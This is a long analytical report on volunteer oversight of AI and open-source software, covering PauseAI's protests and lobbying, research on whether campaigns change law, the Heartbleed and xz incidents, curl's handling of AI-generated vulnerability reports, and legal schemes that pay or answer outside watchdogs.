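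Miller hopes that a million people could one day protest in Westminster after a serious AI disaster. Growing from 1,000 protesters to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years at his original rate, so his plan depends on a sudden surge.

PauseAI had a small surge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon kill everyone. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Even if all the November marchers were among them, at most one in 20 of these people marched, assuming the lowest possible total of 20,000. Many may have lived too far away, but marching also takes most of a Saturday, compared with a minute to sign up.

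Pictures of protests can mislead too. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest at Anthropic's office showed a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman with a megaphone.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

PauseAI's clearest attempt to hold a company to its promises concerned Google and the Seoul commitments, which the Midas Project also tracks. Google had promised to assess its models' risks before release, to be open about how it did so, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved.

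Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety report on the model only some weeks later. In August, PauseAI UK released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which more than 60 British politicians accused the company of failing to keep its commitments. According to Miller, the TIME magazine article that broke the story established that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

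Google DeepMind told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This doesn't contradict the complaint about access, because the institute could have done its tests after the release. Whether Google broke its promise is harder to decide, because in the Seoul text companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and set no deadline for publishing results. A lawyer could have defended Google against both charges, although its excuse for the late report was weak, since calling a model experimental doesn't protect the people who use it.

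A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The letter may well have helped, because it embarrassed Google in front of legislators in the country where DeepMind is based and asked for something the company could easily provide. But Google had signed the EU's code of practice, which has its own provisions on outside evaluation, and it may have planned to share the model anyway.

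Even if the letter caused the change, it didn't create a rule, so Google could still refuse the institute access to a later model. A regulator with the right to demand access could have done so without a letter from 60 politicians.

The letter did help PauseAI gain access to Parliament. Several signatories spoke that December in a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The group sent a memo to all members of Parliament beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes three members used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill at the group's suggestion. Among other things, PauseAI UK had recommended that the institute be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways.

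Other efforts reached fewer people. PauseAI UK described its documentary screening in Parliament as a way to inform members of both houses. When a commenter asked how many had come, Miller said he thought it was two members of Parliament, one lord and four or five staff.

### Does campaigning change the law?

Evidence from other causes suggests that contacting legislators can work. In an experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill. Legislators who heard from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The random choice makes this good evidence, but support for one state bill is a much smaller request than a worldwide halt to an industry.

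The effects of protests are harder to study because people usually protest where opinion is already changing. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on the day of the American Tea Party's first big rallies in April 2009 with similar places where it stayed dry. Dry places had larger rallies, and later had a stronger local movement and more Republican votes. Their representatives in Congress also voted more conservatively. The weather didn't depend on politics, so the larger rallies probably caused these differences.

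The Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people that day, and it was pressing a party that already agreed with much of its programme. PauseAI has never gathered more than about 1,000 people in one place, and no large party has adopted its proposed treaty. The two studies give reason to expect some effect from campaigns like PauseAI's, but they can't show how large it would be.

Irreplaceable compares itself with the nuclear freeze movement. On its website, the group cites the million people who filled New York's Central Park in June 1982 and claims that afterwards "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments never agreed to the freeze the crowd demanded. They signed their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles in 1987, five years after the rally and after a new Soviet leader had come to power. The movement may have made American politicians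 readier to negotiate, but the change of leadership in Moscow also helped.

Public opinion on AI is already fairly close to the campaigners' position. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but he adds that the issue isn't yet extremely important to most of them. People who tell pollsters that AI worries them may still vote on prices or immigration. Campaign groups could be useful even without changing anyone's mind, because they can get people with mild opinions to write letters that politicians have to answer.

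There are several other explanations for the recent political interest in AI:

- Politicians react to events. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November 2026 that the world was at a "tipping point" on AI, nine days after PauseAI marched to Downing Street. But Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that he was telling Parliament about a cyberattack on the government's welfare department, in which the attackers had used AI tools.
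- Industry insiders have raised the alarm themselves. PauseAI UK had campaigned for three years before its membership jumped, and Miller credits the jump to Coxon's warning.
- Donors on both sides spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund opposed to AI regulation, started with over $100 million. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.
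- Some legislators moved before the protesters did. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development on 3 September 2026, almost seven weeks before Irreplaceable's walkout.

PauseAI's most impressive-looking American success is also hard to attribute to the group. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. PauseAI reports, fairly, that its volunteers "and others" had contacted their senators. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also opposed the ban. It's very unlikely that any one group's calls decided such a lopsided vote.

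Governments can also act without a mass movement behind them. In the discussion of Fournes's essay, a reader raised a US government ban involving Fable, an Anthropic model. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure. He then argued, more modestly and more convincingly, that one official can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international agreement needs voters who will defend it.

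A would-be donor also questioned where PauseAI works, since its chapters are mostly in Europe and Australia while American and Chinese companies build the most advanced AI. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that countries outside the AI race could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. That is possible, but PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when Fournes and colleagues wrote.

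### Exaggeration, drift and "manufactured" panic

PauseAI's members make alarming predictions. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Miller told Foot that a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" if development continues. Critics can fairly object that nobody can reliably calculate such a number.

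Estimates like this can also change as people repeat them. Irreplaceable's website quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Foot's article mentions warnings of a 10% chance "by the end of the decade". If Hubinger was the source, someone shortened his timescale by about six years.

Irreplaceable's page also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on the danger of losing control to AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the need to slow down. Campaigners can use these quotations to show that people inside the industry are worried too. The quotations don't show that either man supports a freeze, since slowing down and stopping are different policies.

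Other critics complain that PauseAI is too mild. A supporter who attended the London march in February was disappointed that its speaker didn't mention extinction. The Australian maths teacher estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, and said that his chapter focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. PauseAI UK deliberately talks about jobs and autonomous weapons too, because it sees these worries as a first step towards worrying about extinction.

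The same supporter corrected an account of the citizens' assembly that followed the march. Fournes and colleagues had written that people who came because of AI's current harms ended up agreeing on a pause "of their own accord". The supporter, who was there, remembered tables of about eight people listing their concerns, with no agreement on anything. The organisers had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began. The discrepancy is small, but it shows why a campaign's account of its own success needs to be checked against someone else's.

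A more serious worry is that others could take over the movement. One commenter passed on the argument that a large body of angry voters will attract politicians and companies who are better at using it. The example was the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to restrain the railways but arguably ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies might likewise support a treaty, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and use the rules to shut out competitors. PauseAI replies that a precise demand and a common code of conduct make this harder. An Australian volunteer added that when he suggested ethical investment guidelines to other chapters, a former climate campaigner pointed out within minutes how companies could abuse them. But PauseAI has not yet faced a serious takeover attempt.

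Some conservatives think the alarm is artificial. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, puts "protests" in quotation marks and describes a small but vocal group outside OpenAI and Anthropic. She is right that the crowds are small, and wealthy donors do fund part of the movement, as the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI shows.

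But money explains little of the public concern. PauseAI reports spending under $600,000 across all its countries in its first three years, while Leading the Future, on the other side, began with more than 160 times as much. Donors can pay for T-shirts and organisers, but they would have struggled to make majorities on three continents worried about AI with PauseAI's budget. The charge would be fairer if it concerned the choice of demand, since funders may have helped to make worried people march for a pause instead of stricter liability or better labour laws.

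### The threat to OpenAI's offices

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told staff to stay inside because it had received information about a threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. Stop AI is a small group known for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's buildings.

Stop AI said it had already expelled him. According to the group, he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had made statements rejecting non-violence. The other member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI said it had warned the police. It condemned his actions and repeated its commitment to non-violence.

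If that account is accurate, the group acted responsibly. But the episode showed a risk that a professional evaluator such as METR hardly faces. A protest group accepts almost anyone who turns up, and it tells them that a few companies may be about to kill their families. Nearly everyone who believes this still rejects violence, but a volunteer group has few ways to notice someone who doesn't.

PauseAI treats non-violence as an absolute rule. Fournes and colleagues promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence, and say that being associated with it could be "catastrophic" for the movement. They also want to keep their distance from groups that draw on general hostility to AI. These boundaries are not always clear in practice. Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in February, organised the December march with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive but non-violent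 protest.

Research on earlier movements supports PauseAI's caution about violence. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near non-violent protests shifted towards the Democrats, who were by then the party more associated with civil rights. Violent protests probably pushed white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

Radical groups can also help moderate ones, though. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson and colleagues, reports experiments that described imaginary campaigns to participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. That effect depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart, and many people would struggle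 to distinguish Stop AI, Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and PauseAI US.

The name PauseAI Global shares with PauseAI US has already caused trouble within AI safety. In a comment on Fournes's essay, Dave Kasten accused Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, of unwarranted personal attacks on people who deal with AI companies. He would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI Global while it kept the same name and failed to describe accurately how closely the two were linked at the start. A PauseAI US employee replied that Elmore confronts people who join AI companies because it is wrong to work for a company that may destroy humanity. One reader found much of her writing appealing, while another called her behaviour unacceptable. Elmore's approach may discourage a few people from taking jobs at AI companies, but it also antagonises policy experts whom PauseAI expects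 to write its treaty.

### Money and staff

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) surveyed the movement in late November. Gates and an anonymous co-writer compiled it, but most of the groups wrote their own entries and nobody independently checked their claims. The survey is therefore useful as a directory but much weaker as evidence of what the groups have achieved.

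Gates concludes that donors have given grassroots groups far too little compared with other AI safety work, and that the lack of money makes these groups cautious. A group that expects to run out of money may delay an ambitious campaign just when it could do the most good. Gates founded Humans in Control, so a belief in this kind of work is to be expected, but PauseAI's accounts support the point about funding.

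PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI Global had always covered these costs but could promise to do so only until the end of June 2026. After appealing for donations that spring, Miller reported that individuals had given about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. PauseAI Global then said in its own appeal that it would run out of money in October. The British chapter still organised its largest march in November, so it evidently found money or managed with very little.

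More money may be on the way, but much of it would come from the industry that these groups want to stop. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Stan reports that Alexander Berger, head of the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that other large AI safety donors also have much of their wealth tied up in AI.

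A research institute can take such money fairly easily, but PauseAI would be asking for donations from people whose shares would probably lose value if it succeeded. Some would give anyway, because they are frightened too. Others may prefer a group that asks for better testing, and a campaign that needs their support might soften its demand even if nobody told it to. Small gifts from members would avoid this pressure, but £5,000 doesn't pay for much.

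While the groups look for funding, volunteers take personal risks. Rehman has put her astrophysics degree on hold to campaign, and told Huck that she cries about AI a few times a week. A software developer quit his job after attending PauseAI's Brussels conference and has volunteered full time since March 2026, which he describes as very rewarding. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Fournes's essay asked whether volunteers like these knew that the central organisation might run out of money in October, and what would happen to their projects if it did.

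## Open-source maintainers and the record of relying on unpaid work

Most of the groups that watch AI companies are only a few years old, so nobody knows how they would fare over decades. Open-source software has a much longer record. Its maintainers decide which changes go into a program and repair its faults, and anyone may use the code they publish for free. Banks and governments build their systems on it, often without knowing who looks after it. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that almost half of the most important open-source programs have only one or two people looking after them, on low pay. Because the code and most of the discussions about it are public, outsiders can often trace a failure to decisions made years earlier.

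### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The flaw let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable, and someone used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

A German doctoral student had contributed the faulty code at the end of 2011. An OpenSSL developer reviewed it and missed the mistake, and the project released it in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but no one reported the problem for two years, until researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately.

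OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting, but customers mostly paid for work they wanted done, which left little time for checking old code. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote after the Heartbleed bug that the mystery was why this hadn't happened more often. The companies that depended on OpenSSL had no obvious warning, because a lack of funding is hard to notice from a library's behavior until it fails.

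Within weeks, about a dozen technology companies had each promised $100,000 a year for three years through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Some of this money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, which the companies could easily have afforded in 2011.

### Why nobody paid earlier

Economists call the problem free-riding. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, and a second maintainer would cost $150,000 a year but save each company $1,000 a year in break-ins and emergency repairs. Together the companies would save $1 million a year, more than six times the cost. But a company that hired the maintainer on its own would spend $150,000 to save $1,000.

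The problem remains if the companies split the bill. Each company's share would be $150, which pays for a thousandth of the maintainer's year and produces $1,000 of benefit. The paying company receives only $1 of that, and the other $999 goes to companies that may have paid nothing. Each company does better by waiting for the others to pay, so the library still has only one maintainer.

If one company using the software stood to lose $200,000 a year, it would hire the maintainer itself, even though everyone else would benefit too. This helps explain why large technology companies employ many of the people who work on Linux, while small libraries often get nothing. A disaster can also bring in funding, because companies then raise their estimates of what they could lose. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, admits to being jealous of projects that once "shipped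 a horrible bug", because some of them then got the money to hire full-time engineers.

### How many maintainers are unpaid

Tidelift, a company that sells a service through which businesses pay maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 44% were unpaid and would have liked payment, while another 16% were unpaid and didn't want any. A further 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it. The unpaid share was the same as in 2023. Tidelift had a commercial reason to publicise these numbers, and the respondents may not be typical of maintainers.

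Unpaid maintainers have far less time for their projects than paid ones. DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that 78% of unpaid maintainers spent ten hours a week or less on their projects, while 82% of professionals spent more than 20. Grams reports that unpaid maintainers are also more often alone, with 61% having no co-maintainer, compared with 26% of paid ones. The team behind SLSA, a set of rules for secure software, had to drop a requirement that two people review every change because so many projects have only one maintainer.

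Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security practices. Pay probably explains part of this, since many of these practices take time. But large, well-run projects also attract money more easily, so the survey can't show how much pay improves security.

Sonar's *maintainer burnout is real* reports that 58% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting. Asked why, 51% said they had lost interest, 44% cited burnout, and 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile. If only those who had quit or considered quitting were asked for reasons, about a quarter of all the maintainers cited burnout, rather than 44%.

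Researchers have also measured unpaid work on Reddit, where volunteers run each community, decide what may stay online and ban people who break the rules. This work is closer than programming to what many AI overseers do. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, obtained private logs from 126 communities, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 moderators.

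The logs recorded when a moderator finished each action but not when they started it. Li and colleagues therefore counted the time since the moderator's previous action, if it was no more than 60 seconds. For isolated actions, they used the median time the same person took on that kind of task. They then used a statistical model to extend the result to all of Reddit, and estimated that moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. American freelancers offering similar work charged a median of $20 an hour. At that rate, the moderators' work was worth about $3.4 million a year, roughly 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

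The hour count is a minimum because the logs leave out messages to users and discussions among moderators. A companion paper by the same researchers, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), found that counting only publicly visible actions drastically underestimates the work. The dollar figure is less reliable because it is based on the advertised rates of 31 Americans. The median rate among 50 freelancers in the Philippines, where American platforms employ many moderators, was $6 an hour, which would value the same work at about $1 million. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among moderators, still cites $3.4 million as the minimum value, although that is the minimum only at American rates.

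Reddit's moderators are unpaid even though a single company benefits directly from their work and could afford to pay for it. Reddit doesn't need to pay them because enough people care about their communities to do the work for nothing. Free-riding among many small users therefore doesn't explain the lack of pay. The median moderator in the sample spent ten seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the work. A volunteer group with hundreds of members may likewise depend on a few dozen of them.

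### A stranger takes over xz

For years Lasse Collin worked largely alone and without pay to maintain xz, a file compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next spring, other people Collin didn't know started complaining on the project's mailing list about how slowly he worked, and one of them wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer."

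Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded the complainers that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Another complainer expressed sympathy and suggested he hand the project over. Jia Tan was patient and competent, and by 2023 was publishing new versions of xz. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have given its maker access to a vast number of computers.

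Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The complainers left almost no other trace online and were probably part of the same operation. Collin had no colleague who could ask where they had come from, and no employer to tell him to take a month off. He accepted help, as people often advise exhausted volunteers to do.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March because logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should have. By then the altered code had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers used. Freund was paid by his employer and had the skill and time to investigate a small delay. The xz organisation would not have caught the backdoor itself, because the attacker was by then running much of the project.

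With a paid co-maintainer, Collin would have been under less pressure to trust a stranger quickly. Paying someone also usually involves finding out who they are. The attack would still have been possible, since Jia Tan could have applied for the job.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that about two-thirds of maintainers in the Tidelift survey had become less trusting of contributors. Their caution makes sense, but if maintainers spend longer checking newcomers, those who work alone, like Collin, have even less time and find it harder to get honest help.

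### Worthless reports and curl's bounty

Stenberg's project, curl, is software for moving data across the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Companies that buy support contracts have paid for his full-time work on curl since 2019. But serving on the project's six-person security team is volunteer work, even for him, as he explains in *The 2026 curl team*. He describes the job as "mostly thankless work without a paycheck".

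From 2019, curl also ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders more than $100,000 for reporting 87 genuine security flaws. During 2025, people hoping for a reward increasingly sent in chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. A maintainer may need hours to disprove a report that takes a minute to generate. The share of reports that were correct, once more than 15%, fell below 5% in 2025.

curl's security team ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Rewards encourage people to submit guesses when there is no penalty for being wrong, as the Allen Institute had found when testers of its OLMo model mass-produced attacks for $50 awards. The team also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for handling them, to GitHub, where curl's developers share their code. Stenberg called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and the team returned to HackerOne in March without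 restoring the rewards.

By spring the worthless reports had almost stopped. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models also improved greatly at about the same time. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who dates the change to the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and similar programmes at OpenAI. Stenberg called the new period *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). People kept sending reports though they could no longer be paid, and many now described real problems.

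### A flood of genuine flaws

By late May the security team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on the reports and was worried about his teammates. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. In October about ten reports arrived each day for several days, according to the 24 October 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, his regular email about the project.

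Other projects had the same trouble. Poireault reports that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, found its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because many researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's developers, whom companies began paying for after Heartbleed, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month but were getting roughly 70 by August.

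Some people advise Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI's help. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. The project has no legal duty to fix them, but some of its developers have contracts that require them to supply secure versions. Refusing to register minor flaws wouldn't work either, because researchers can appeal to the programme that runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

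Since 26 October the curl team has asked people to report less serious flaws publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only the worst ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess reports and check repairs. He admits that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The team accepted this loss of security because its members were close to exhaustion.

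The change seems to have brought in more help. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 reports that curl had accepted code from over 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year, and that volunteers were submitting fixes for publicly listed bugs. Many used AI tools themselves. Stenberg had to spend more time reviewing their work, so the policy shifted some of the burden without removing it. The project had already limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

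Reviewing proposed changes has become a large part of the problem for open-source maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated. This figure doesn't measure waste, because some of the AI-generated code may be good. But maintainers on the largest projects ranked burnout as their top concern about AI-assisted work. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help check contributions.

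Anthropic's free OSS-Scanner service shows why finding flaws is now easier than the work that follows. The curl project joined after Anthropic found a serious flaw in its software, and in November the scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. For one of the rejected four, the scanner proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

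The scanner correctly reported that something was wrong in 41 of 45 cases. That is excellent accuracy, but it also gave the maintainers 41 things to fix, most of which no user had noticed. Some reports included a usable fix, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. Another 25 findings arrived in early December. By then, 19 confirmed flaws were awaiting publication with the next release, and the team put the new batch aside until after that release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 5 December 2026.

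### Who helps now

Companies, foundations and governments have started several programmes to deal with the large number of reports that open-source maintainers receive. Some provide people, while others mainly filter the reports before maintainers see them.

| Programme | Who runs it | What it offers | Progress reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Engineers in Residence | Alpha-Omega, with open-source foundations | Paid engineers who check reports and help with repairs | 26 engineers in 11 software communities |
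| Athena | Chainguard, with about two dozen companies | Removal of duplicates; batches of reports and patches | Over 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches by June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | A shared team for responding to flaws | Due to start taking reports in September |
| MDASH pilot | GitHub and Microsoft | Findings checked before maintainers receive them | 99 reports to six projects |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repairs to packages that Red Hat's business customers use | Launched in May |
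| Gold Eagle | US government | A clearinghouse for vulnerability reports | Launched in July |

Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* page describes engineers who are probably the most direct help to maintainers, because they do the work maintainers lack time for. In Drupal, a system for building websites, they joined a volunteer security team that published 256 warnings about flaws between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. Without the engineers, the volunteers would probably have had a growing backlog of reports.

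Alpha-Omega also estimates that its engineers will check, sort or repair about 7,300 findings in six months, but it extrapolated the figure from two-week surveys. The total counts rejected reports the same as repaired flaws, so it is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become. The engineers' first contracts lasted six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which is involved in the programme, says the work needs lasting funding. The foundation's monthly count of published flaws rose from one in January to 80 in August.

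Filtering can also save maintainers a great deal of work. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports. A small team might manage its share, about 16 per project. Athena's coalition also supplies patches, but SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) gives about ten findings for every patch and doesn't explain what happened to the other nine, some of which may have been duplicates.

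Public money has also paid for ordinary maintenance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, has supported work on curl and other widely used projects. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. These sums are useful, since even two salaries can greatly improve a neglected project, as they did after Heartbleed.

But funding tends to go to projects that have already drawn attention. Xz still had a single unpaid maintainer when Jia Tan arrived to help him, more than seven years after Heartbleed, and most maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey were still unpaid. Lightwell is meant to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers, so software they don't use may get little from it. Stenberg wrote in May that he expected no significant change in who pays for curl.

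The curl project gives everyone its latest version, but Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 23 August 2026 explains that only customers get older versions with security fixes added. This gives a company a reason to pay even if its competitors free-ride. The arrangement suits software that businesses are slow to upgrade, but few small libraries could sell enough support to employ anyone.

Money can't always replace a team of maintainers quickly. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027. In *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026, Stenberg doubts that another skilled team will appear by then, and curl may have to drop support for the library.

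### How far the comparison holds for AI

Freund could open xz's code, find what had slowed his machine and publish the evidence. Linux distributors then withdrew the altered versions without asking Jia Tan's permission. People who oversee AI from outside can rarely do either. The Midas Project, for example, had no way to check whether OpenAI's staff had privately assigned the missing risk tiers. Allan Brooks had a complete record of his conversations with ChatGPT, but he couldn't inspect or repair the system that had misled him.

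Open models only slightly narrow the gap between what volunteers can do in AI and what they can do in open-source software. Anyone can download an open model, test it and retrain a copy. But a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, and a repaired copy doesn't reach people who use the company's version. Volunteers of equal skill will therefore probably achieve less in AI than in open-source software. Even there, code that anyone may inspect can go unchecked, as the Heartbleed bug showed.

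AI-written reports could also cause more trouble for AI overseers than for programmers. Stenberg finds that the reports he receives now often include a short program that triggers the flaw, which a maintainer can run to check the claim, but nobody can rerun a wrongful arrest or a month-long conversation that fed a delusion. If AI tools start producing many plausible accounts of such events, the few editors of the AI Incident Database will have to check them against news stories and court records, much of it by hand.

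Volunteer AI safety work has almost the same free-rider problem as open-source software. Thousands of people use that database, but a company that pays for it helps its competitors as much as itself. The database has had to look for sponsors among compliance firms.

Infiltrating a volunteer AI safety group would do different damage from infiltrating an open-source project. Jia Tan gained control of code that ran on other people's machines, and no incident editor or protest organiser has anything like that power. If an infiltrator distorted an incident record, outsiders could check it against its sources. A support group is more vulnerable, because its moderators hear about members' psychiatric histories and may read their private chats. The Human Line Project's moderators, who are often still recovering themselves, would have good reason to welcome a patient stranger who offered to take some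 shifts.

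## Legal ways to pay, protect or answer outside overseers

California pays consumer groups to argue against higher electricity prices. British regulators have 90 days to answer a formal complaint from certain consumer bodies. The EU requires online platforms to prioritise reports from some organisations, and American environmental law lets private citizens sue polluters. Lawmakers didn't design these arrangements for AI, but each addresses a problem that AI safety volunteers and watchdogs share, either that nobody pays them or that nobody has to respond to them.

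| Arrangement | Who can use it | What others must do | Who pays the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenor compensation (California) | Utility customers and groups that represent them | The utilities commission must pay for contributions that shaped its decision | The utility, which recovers the cost from its customers |
| Super-complaints (UK) | Consumer bodies that ministers have designated | The regulator must publish a response with reasons within 90 days | Nobody |
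| Trusted flaggers (EU) | Organisations that a national regulator has approved | Platforms must give their notices priority | Nobody |
| Citizen suits (US Clean Water Act) | People whose interests the pollution harms | The polluter must answer in court | The polluter, if the citizen wins |

### Paid to argue with utilities

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much private electricity, gas and water companies may charge. A company that wants to charge more sends lawyers and economists to make its case, and customers pay for them through their bills. Each household has only a few dollars a month at stake, so hardly any would hire a lawyer to reply. Open-source libraries lack maintainers for the same reason.

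California also lets people and groups that represent residential or small business customers claim their costs for taking part in Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decisions, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program Guide*. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* (2025), says the commission "shall award" reasonable fees if the group made a substantial contribution to the decision and taking part without payment would be a significant financial hardship. A contribution counts if the commission adopts at least part of what the group argued. The group has 60 days after the final decision to submit its claim, and CPUC compares the group's fees with market rates for similar work.

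The largest recipient is TURN, a consumer group. It asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and was awarded $24.8 million, or 94%, according to an Orange County Register article by Sforza that TURN reposted on its site. TURN is a professional operation, with 12 lawyers and five policy analysts who work on about 100 cases in a typical year.

In one recent case, the utility PG&E wanted higher caps on certain costs for 2025 and 2026. TURN argued that the company had overstated growth in demand, and proposed a rate of 1% a year. CPUC agreed that PG&E's evidence was inadequate, adopted the 1% rate and reduced the caps by more than $1.2 billion in total. It issued the decision on 4 September 2025, and TURN claimed its costs on 31 October, three days before the deadline. In such a claim, the group lists each argument beside the pages of the decision that accepted it, and the commission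 marks the ones it has verified. The $1.2 billion is a cut in planned capital spending, which customers would have repaid over many years, so they don't save the full amount immediately.

Payment can be very slow. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists a $91,724.58 claim that the Center for Biological Diversity filed in October 2024 and that was still with staff almost 22 months later. An established group can plan for such a delay, but a volunteer who took unpaid leave to prepare the evidence probably couldn't.

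### Ninety days to answer

A super-complaint entitles the complainant to a published reply, but not to money. Section 11 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, *Super-complaints to OFT*, lets a designated consumer body complain that some feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must publish a response within 90 days, stating what it proposes to do, if anything, and why.

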